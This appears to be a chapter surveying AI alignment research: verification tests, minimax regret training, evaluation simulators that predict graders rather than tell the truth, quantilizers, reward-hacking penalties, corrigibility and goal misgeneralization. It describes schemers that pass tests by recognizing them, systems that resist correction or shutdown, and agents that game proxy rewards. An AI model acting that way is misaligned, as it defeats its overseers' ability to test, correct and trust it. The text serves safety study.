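In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues worked out how far developers can rule out variants in groups when they do have a list. They wanted a short set of questions, like a driving test, that would show whether any given system acts as a human wants.

They call a system *ε-value aligned* in an environment if, starting from any state, its policy earns a total reward within ε of the highest possible under the human's reward function. An environment is a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A system with a very strange goal can be ε-value aligned, because the definition concerns only what the system does. But the definition covers every state, so acting perfectly from 999 states and disastrously from one is not enough.

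Suppose that the human and the system both value a weighted sum of the same known attributes. If an assistant gives accuracy a weight of a and pleasantness a weight of p, we can draw its goal as a point on a plane. The graders' two original preferences require a to be more than 2p and less than 4p, so each leaves only the points on one side of a line. With more attributes, each preference leaves only the weights on one side of a flat surface, a region called a *half-space*. Choices in longer tasks work the same way, except that the tester compares the total of each attribute that the system can expect to collect after each action, with later amounts counting for less.

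The *consistent reward set* of a policy contains every reward function under which that policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that this set is an intersection of half-spaces, the region on the right side of every dividing surface. A tester cannot safely accept every system whose goal lies in this region, because the region includes its boundary, and goals on the boundary can be unsafe. One boundary goal gives every attribute a weight of zero. An assistant with this goal rates all replies equally, so it could send the worst reply available instead of the one the graders want. Another boundary goal has a = 2 and p = 1. It gives (6, 5) and (5, 7) the same score of 17, so the assistant might send either.

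Brown and colleagues remove the boundary by requiring the system to strictly prefer each of the human's best actions to each inferior one. They call the remaining region the *aligned reward polytope* and prove that any system that maximizes a goal inside it acts optimally by the human's standard. In the two-preference example, the polytope consists of the goals with a positive p and an a between 2p and 4p.

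Most preferences in such a test are redundant. Of the 7,260 pairs of replies with whole-number scores, two limit the relative weight of accuracy to between about 2.67 and 3.33, and the graders' preferences on all the other pairs follow from those limits. A developer who sees an assistant choose correctly on those two pairs can therefore rule out every weighted sum of accuracy and pleasantness that would contradict the graders on any pair.

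Two questions also suffice in one of the paper's examples, in which a robot crosses a small island. The robot gains 50 points for reaching the green goal square, and loses 1 point for each white square and 50 for each water square. The first question checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white squares, and the second checks whether it would rather cross white squares than enter the water.

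The test can reject a system that would behave perfectly. Suppose the assistant can send (6, 5), (5, 8) or (5, 7), which the graders score at 23, 23 and 22. An assistant that gives accuracy 1.9 times the weight of pleasantness sends (5, 8), which ties for the highest score. But it also prefers (5, 7) to (6, 5), so it fails the test. A developer who cares most about safety may accept such rejections.

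The minimum length of the test depends on what the tester can find out. If the tester can ask for the system's weights, one question is enough. If the tester can see only the reward the system assigns to individual states, the test needs at most as many states as there are attributes. But Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can only sample a system's actions and knows nothing about how it chooses them, no finite number of samples can establish exact alignment. For example, a system that makes a random mistake 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 observations without one.

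They also tried building tests from people's preferences instead of a written reward function. In a simulated driving task with a simulated human, the best tests classified every system correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

### Checking every state

Brown and colleagues also prove a result that requires no list of attributes, but the tester must know how much the human values every state and be able to build custom artificial environments. The tester first scales the human's values from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, so that a state rated 0.6 is worth as much as a 60% chance of the best state and a 40% chance of the worst.

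The tester then builds two environments. In each state of both, the system can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. In the first environment, the chance of the best state is slightly below the human's rating of the current state, so a system with the intended goal stays. In the second, the chance is slightly above the rating, so it gambles. If the margin is 0.05 and the human rates a state at 0.6, a system that refuses the gamble at 55% and takes it at 65% must rate the state between 0.55 and 0.65. A system that chooses correctly in every state of both environments therefore has a goal that rates each state within 0.05 of the human's rating.

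This limits its loss in every environment with the same states and the same human values, no matter how much the actions and their consequences differ. The required margin is ε(1 − d)/2, where d is the discount factor, the number below 1 by which the system multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If d is 0.9, the system can collect at most 10 points in total, and a margin of 0.05 guarantees that it loses at most 1 of them.

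The two environments together exclude every harmful spike, including the near miss that caused the train crash in the railway example. Humans rate a crash at 0, the setting where only train 2 turns at 0.7, and the best setting, where both trains go straight, at 0.9. In the first test environment, a system in the 0.7 setting can stay there or take a gamble with a 73% chance of both trains going straight and a 27% chance of a crash. A system with the human goal values the gamble at only 0.66, so it stays. A system with the near-miss goal rates a crash at 1.0, so it values the gamble at 0.93, takes it and fails the test.

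Brown and colleagues count this as a two-query test because each query returns the system's whole policy in one environment. A whole policy contains a decision for every state, so with twenty switches the two queries would cover more than two million decisions. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many rival goals there are, but the work grows with the number of states. A developer who checked only a sample of states would again miss most spikes.

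All of these tests except the one that samples an unknown system's actions assume that the system is *rational*, meaning that its actions maximize some reward function. This assumption lets a tester infer from a few choices how the system will act in other situations. A kludge may not be rational in this sense, because it has a patchwork of narrow motives. A system that was indifferent between all states could also pass the two-environment test by luck.

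Brown and colleagues consider the shared list of attributes their biggest assumption. They reply that the attributes can be as complicated as necessary, including ones a neural network has learned, and that robots can sometimes detect when their list lacks something a human cares about. But a developer who left length off the list could still miss the assistant that values length.

The proofs also assume that the system's answers reflect what it would do outside the test. A schemer that recognized the test would give the same answers as a system with the intended goal, and it could do this as easily in the artificial environments as in an interview.

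### Training on the worst cases

Developers can't build every environment, but they can look for the ones where a system does badly and train it on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this approach using their example of the mouse that may learn to seek the corner of the maze instead of the cheese.

A *level* is one situation, here one maze layout. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best result on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C. Moving the cheese usually produces a distinguishing level, but not if the only route to the corner leads through the cheese.

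Ordinary training averages over a fixed mix of levels, so a proxy can pass if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in score. If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing and any average score within 1% of the best is good enough, a mouse that always goes to the corner passes. Drawing more levels from the same mix doesn't help, because the share of distinguishing ones stays the same.

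*Minimax regret* training instead evaluates each policy by its regret on the mix of levels where that regret is largest. For the corner-seeking mouse, that mix contains only distinguishing levels, so the mouse's policy no longer meets the training criterion if it loses more than 1% of the attainable score on those levels.

The proof that this works in general is short. A policy that can see the layout could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 1% of that minimum has a regret of at most 1% on every mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. The proof doesn't depend on any particular proxy, so it rules out every harmful one, including those that nobody has thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that a policy must meet this standard to withstand every possible change in the mix.

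Using regret instead of reward matters because training that selected the levels where the mouse scored lowest could settle on mazes where walls cut off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the mouse would learn nothing. Its regret there is also zero, because no policy could do better, so minimax regret training does not select them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-world tasks. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

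| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third task, the unintended behaviour was to keep collecting keys when there were already enough for all the chests.

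The regret-based methods collect levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those. One method can only replay levels already drawn from the usual mix, while a more advanced one also makes small edits to them. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. Given the exact regret, computed by solving each maze, the advanced method did very well in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

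The other versions failed when distinguishing levels fell below some share of the mix, because a method can't emphasize levels that almost never appear. The edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment, edits that could do so prevented the unintended behaviour even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

Estimating regret caused a different failure. Outside simple mazes, nobody knows the best possible score, so the practical methods compare the agent's current average on a level with its highest score there. If an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a level, its estimated regret is zero even though it could have opened two more, so the method does not prioritize that level for training. In the keys task, the advanced method did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did.

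Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare failures. But their guarantee covers only levels that developers can produce before deployment, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from its variants. They acknowledge that rewards are often unreliable in such unusual cases.

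### Honest answers and approved answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the reward is unreliable because the evaluators don't know the right answer. It considers developers who want an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers can't observe. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable.

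Rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system with enough information has true beliefs, so its honest answers are also the true ones. But developers can only reward answers they believe to be true.

In one of their examples, a system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Suppose every training label is right. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both goals earn full reward on every training example, and they lead to different answers only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system with the second goal an *evaluation simulator*.

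Their main theorem concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method selects only for optimal performance in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of the honest system. They prove this by showing that the two systems' goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, so the feedback can't favour either. The theorem follows from a more general result that applies to any two goals of this kind, whether or not the task involves answering questions.

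Adding distinguishing situations to training, which worked for the mouse, can make matters worse here. If the engineer labels a subtly flawed program as correct, the honest system loses reward and the evaluation simulator gains it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm, since the honest answer may still earn the most reward on average. Minimax regret training would be especially vulnerable to predictable mistakes because it selects situations where a system's measured regret is high, and for an honest system these include every situation where the evaluator is wrong.

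Developers can rule out the goal of matching the engineer's judgment by planting flaws that they know about but the engineer doesn't, and rewarding the system for finding them. The system could still have the goal of matching the judgment of the people who planted the flaws, which differs from honesty only where they too would be fooled. With better evaluators, the two goals differ only in rarer and harder cases, but they still differ as long as there are questions that the best available evaluators would get wrong.

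The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It counts a training method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, the method could produce either. Someone with good evidence that inductive bias favours honesty could therefore reject the conclusion, though the system's behaviour in training would not provide that evidence. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings, which might show whether it is predicting the code or the engineer. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such methods to provide feedback in training.

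## The view that harm can be limited without ruling variants out

An assistant that predicts the engineer's opinion instead of reporting the truth may pass every test its developers can devise. The developers can still limit how hard it searches for high-scoring actions and try to keep the ability to change it later. The near-miss goal in the railway example was nearly harmless at low optimizing power, so limiting that power could make such a goal tolerable even if no one identifies it.

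Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe but a capable enough system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. The paper also shows that limiting capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. But a developer has to find that amount without knowing how the system's goal is wrong.

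### Choosing from the top few percent

Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit in a 2016 workshop paper. Her *quantilizer* uses a fraction q, a goal that scores actions, and a *base distribution*. The base distribution gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks toward zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the person might conceivably take.

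The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1, and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. In the railway with twenty switches, the single crash setting has a base probability of about one in a million if every setting is equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability at most about one in ten thousand, even if the crash scores highest under its goal.

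The same reasoning limits expected harm. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted source. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the limit as 10 times for a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of actions and 100 times for one that uses the top 1%. The proof doesn't depend on the goal, so the limit holds for every near miss, including those nobody has thought of.

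Quantilizers also avoid a problem with simpler designs that accept any good enough action. Such a system might build a maximizer and hand it the job, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. The probability that a quantilizer would do this is at most 1/q times the probability that the person would.

### What the limit costs

The cap applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. If a medical researcher would find a particular cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would propose it at most once in ten million. It can reliably match the trusted source's better attempts, but it will rarely do anything the source would almost never do.

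A quantilizer also depends heavily on the base distribution. If the person would do something disastrous once in a hundred times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it every time. Developers would have to estimate the base distribution from examples, and if they overestimated an action's probability a thousandfold, the quantilizer's limit on that action's probability would be a thousand times too high. A commenter on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

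The proof also assumes that whatever the goal leaves out can only make an action worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines goals that can also underrate actions. Suppose nine in ten of the person's actions are 1 point better than the goal's score for them, and the rest are 9 points worse. The average error is zero, so the goal looks accurate when averaged over a sample. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may draw only from the bad tenth, and then every action it takes is 9 points worse than its score. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

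Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the score. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game with q = 0.01. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only game with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers learned from recorded play and only approximated the ideal version, which may explain part of the gap.

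Risk also adds up over repeated choices. If a quantilizer has a one in ten thousand chance of disaster each time it acts, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent actions is about 63%, compared with about 1% for a person whose chance is one in a million each time. The risk can grow even more when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes three steps in a row, and the person would take each one 1% of the time. The person would complete the sequence once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step could complete it every time. Applying q once to whole plans would restore the one in ten thousand limit, but it would require a trustworthy probability for every plan.

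### A penalty for straying from a reference policy

Developers can also let a system optimize freely but penalize it for moving away from a *reference policy*, a way of behaving they already consider acceptable. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan worked out how large the penalty should be.

They call a reward function a "correlated proxy" if its scores have a correlation r above zero with the true reward, across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. A goal that gives accuracy a weight of 2.9 instead of 3 would normally qualify, and so would the length goal. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which any reversed ranking counts, however slight.

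One example is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars drive among many human drivers. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars that maximized average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which human drivers almost never do. Highway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps never got anywhere.

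Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Let χ² (chi-squared) be a measure of how far the new behaviour has moved from the reference. It equals the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does each thing than the reference policy did, minus 1. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

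(G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Suppose that r is 0.8, that a system makes a single choice, and that the proxy scores of the reference policy's choices follow a bell curve. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q has a χ² of 1/q − 1. If it keeps the top third, G is about 1.09 and χ² is 2, so the true reward rises by at least 0.30 standard deviations. If it keeps the top 1%, G is about 2.67 but χ² is 99, and the formula allows a loss of more than 4 standard deviations. That loss need not happen, but the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

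The penalty has to cover the situations a system reaches as well as the actions it picks in them. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step eventually left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward with the χ² penalty in five simulated tasks (higher is better).

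| Task | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not trained |
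| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a worse result than the reference policy. With a penalty on situations and actions, every result was better, though in the pandemic task most of the possible improvement was not achieved. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. The penalty on situations and actions reduces this problem because it worked across a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions alone.

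Staying close to the reference policy helps only if the proxy is a reasonable guide to the true reward under that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs in which optimizing one proxy lowers the true reward from the start. Such a proxy isn't positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that does things the reference policy never does.

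### Systems that accept correction

A system with a slightly wrong goal might also be safe if people can find its mistakes and fix them. Nate Soares and colleagues described *corrigible* systems in 2015. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts by its programmers to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and tends to repair safety measures that break.

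In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a roughly corrigible system is good enough, because it would help to remove its remaining errors. He imagined a system that tries to do what its overseer would currently want it to do, but knows those wishes only roughly. Rough knowledge is enough for it to predict that the overseer wants it to stop when they press the off button, doesn't want it to lie, and would like it to understand their wishes better. The system therefore helps the overseer improve its understanding. If it helps to build a successor, it aims the successor at what the overseer wants, not at its own distorted version of those wishes. Christiano concluded that nearby starting goals, which together form what he called a *basin of attraction*, all lead to the same acceptable place.

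Suppose the assistant's weight on accuracy is 2.5 and the intended weight is 3. Its developers notice that it prefers a (3, 9) reply to a (6, 1) reply and retrain it. If each correction removes half of the error, the weight is within 0.02 of 3 after five corrections. An assistant that valued its weight of 2.5 for its own sake would have a reason to prevent these corrections, since a version with a weight of 3 would sometimes send replies that are worse by its current goal.

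The argument depends on why the system accepts correction. Suppose a system has almost the same long-term values as its overseer and accepts correction only because it expects this to serve those values. Christiano thought that a slight difference in values could then turn the two into adversaries, because the system would resist any correction it judged to be a loss by its own values. A system that cares directly about what the overseer wants from it would treat the same small difference as something to fix.

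### Nearly corrigible systems

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what is wrong and fix it. Corrigibility matters because a system without it generally has reasons to interfere with this process. On this reading, errors shrink only as fast as engineers find and understand them, so an error that no test exposes remains even if the system is willing to be corrected.

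A system also has to learn willingness to be corrected, so training can produce near misses of that too. A system might treat accepting a correction as worth 100 points. If it never had to lose more than 20 points by stopping in training, it always stopped, but it will resist when stopping would lose it 500. Another system might obey whoever uses the developers' test interface, because all its training corrections came through it. In the online debate over Christiano's argument, one story describes an AI that resolves to always help its supervisor unless the supervisor someday tries to hurt a friend of the AI. The AI expects the exception never to matter, but it is no longer corrigible.

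Errors in an AI system's willingness to accept correction are harder to repair than a wrong weight on accuracy because they affect the means of repair. Engineers can change almost anything about a distant space probe's programming, including the programming language it accepts, as long as it receives their radio signals. If they upload instructions that stop it from receiving those signals, they can't send a fix. The range of acceptable goals could therefore allow large errors in most values but only very small errors in the willingness to accept correction.

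How narrow the basin is depends partly on how many features must survive further training. If corrigibility needed 100 features, each with an independent 99% chance of surviving, the chance of keeping all of them would be only about 37%. Defenders of the basin idea reply that the features aren't independent and that training tends to change a system in relatively few directions, though both sides are arguing mostly from intuition.

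Researchers also disagree about what a system should learn. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, a system must neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown, since people might want a system to encourage it when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. The paper also limits the requirement to specified circumstances. A system that asked its developers to turn it off would satisfy this version but violate Thornley's, so a developer has to decide which behaviour is correct before testing for it.

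### Making correction outrank the task

A large enough reward for a task can outweigh a learned preference for accepting correction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prevent this by giving a system five separate goals in a fixed order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing its task. The paper also covers a class of environments in which the system can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophes earn a positive reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility across this class if the system simply maximizes that reward.

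The basic proof covers one round of a game in which the assistant can act at once, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or turn the assistant off. Suppose the five goals have weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Deference, which has the weight of 100, scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once, so acting at once scores 200 points lower than waiting on this goal. Acting could gain at most 120 points on truthfulness, 50 on avoiding irreversible changes and 20 on the task, a total of 190, so the assistant waits. If the task could be worth between −16 and 16, acting could gain 202 points, and the guarantee would fail. The design therefore works only if the developers know the most that any task can be worth.

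Real systems would have to learn these goals, so Nayebi also allows for errors. The one-round version assumes that the learned total differs from the correct one by at most a fixed amount in every possible course of events. The proof then limits the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible, and this limit rises with the size of the error. With the weights above, the total can range over 460 points, but an error of 2 points in a single course of events raises the limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof therefore assumes that the system's goal is near the correct one everywhere, which good behaviour in training can't establish.

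Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to systems that create other systems, with the error in each goal measured as an average. An average can hide a large error in the rare situation where a nearly corrigible system would resist correction. Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is whether the training data cover enough cases and whether learning generalizes from them. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every system an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible, though checks over a limited period remain feasible.

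A corrigible system can still do harm. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that turning the system off at the start does no harm on average and that the person turns it off whenever, given what they can observe, letting it act would be worse than stopping it. An engineer who regularly approves code with flaws too subtle to notice doesn't meet the second condition. The assistant will wait for that engineer's approval, get it, and install the flawed program.

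## Evidence from game-playing agents and classifiers on which goal is learned

When several goals would fit an AI system's training, how much its developer needs tests, restrictions or corrections depends partly on which goal the system learns. Researchers have studied which goal is learned in game-playing agents and in classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and all used networks far smaller than today's leading language models.

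### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates a new layout for every level so that an agent can't just memorize a route. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally still ran to the end, as skilfully as before.

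Running right and fetching the coin had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward can't explain why the agent learned to run right. Chance doesn't explain it well either, because the behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the network's starting settings. The learning method itself seems to have favoured running right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress.

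When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in new levels, and increasing that share made them more likely still. An agent that ignored the coin in those levels would lose at most 2% of the reward. A loss that small could have left the proxy in place, but here it was enough to change the agents' behaviour.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with their own agents and 10 random seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they collected coins only by chance. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in it.

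A maze game gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse like the one in the earlier example, with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it learned to seek the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region in steps. The agents improved as it grew, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

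One explanation is that the extra levels ruled out one proxy and left a broader one. If the cheese can be on any of four squares, it is in the exact corner only a quarter of the time, so "go to the corner" soon fails, while "go to that part of the maze and then look for cheese" still works every time. Each time the region grows, the current proxy fails but a slightly wider one still works.

The amount of variety an agent needs therefore differs from game to game, as it did in the minimax-regret experiments. Variety within the last fifth of the level was enough in CoinRun, but variety within a small region was not enough in the maze.

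The third game was an earlier version of the keys-and-chests task, in which each chest an agent opened earned a reward and used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in their own inventory at the top of the screen. Varying the layouts of the training levels didn't prevent this behavior because keys were scarcer than chests in all of them.

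Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has broken down. It compares how well two kinds of model explain the agent's path, one that heads for some goal and one that reacts in fixed ways to what is in front of it. They tested the method on rule-generated paths in a small grid. For a path that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, it gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking. For a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route, the probability was about 7%. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

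### Two goals in one agent

The CoinRun agents had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow from the current position. Training adjusted the actor toward moves that turned out better than the critic estimated, so one might expect the actor to pursue whatever the critic rated highly.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by showing it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. They then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

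The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. All three goals lead to the same place in the training levels. A developer who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Even if the critic had the right goal, the actor could still learn a proxy for what the critic values.

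### When the agent's own skill changes the situation

Developers may hope that an agent with a crude goal will learn a better one with experience. Shah and colleagues saw this happen, though with a drawback. Their agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down in a grid that held up to 10 trees. New trees appeared faster when more were standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one left, and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase and no way to restart the grid.

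At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so trees were plentiful and every improvement in chopping raised its reward. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fitted this experience equally well. As the agent became skilled, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it was training in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It then learned to leave the last few trees alone. Eventually it chopped freely only when at least seven trees were standing, and the grids usually held between six and nine.

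With more experience, the agent thus replaced a simple goal with the more complicated intended one. But it encountered situations that distinguished the two goals only after it was skilled enough to cause them, and by then it had destroyed the forest. In another version, no new trees could appear once the last was gone, so the forest never recovered. Later experience can correct a nearly right goal only if the system's mistakes leave it something to learn from.

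Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and they acknowledge that such examples give little evidence of how common it is. They found one case in an agent that other researchers had already trained. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it had often trained with a partner that knew the right order. When its partner instead visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its penalties, so in principle it had the information to stop.

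Training with a wider range of partners might fix this, but Shah and colleagues think it is hard to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. Some features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, may stay the same throughout training, and a system's goal can come to depend on any of them.

### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. Whether it is a failure depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to find yellow things or lines.

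Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this result. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the red line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. This cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

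The first 100 agents differed only in their random seeds. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Nearly all of these agents found their way around the maze as well as before, so the same training procedure had produced equally capable agents with different goals.

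The explanation is that the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the green grid, where a red line doesn't show up against a black background. With black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between choosing a green line and choosing a red one. That choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly each agent preferred the gem to the red line.

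Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour or shape came from an arbitrary choice of grid. A developer who considered only "yellow" and "line" as possible goals would have missed the one that many of the agents had learned. But the choice of grid doesn't fully explain the agents' preferences. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one grid, so there was no choice of grid to make. The agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

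Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, a developer who trained and tested 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of never seeing this goal.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train a system on one task and then on another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this affects an agent's goal. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained some of them on a second goal. Afterwards, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no agent had learned to seek.

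The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training had required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair, and were right about 90% of the time.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the 2022 result. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network they used, since earlier work had found that such networks tend to classify images by shape. Their agents also had a different task and different objects from the earlier agents. Together, the three studies suggest that game-playing agents do not consistently favour either colour or shape.

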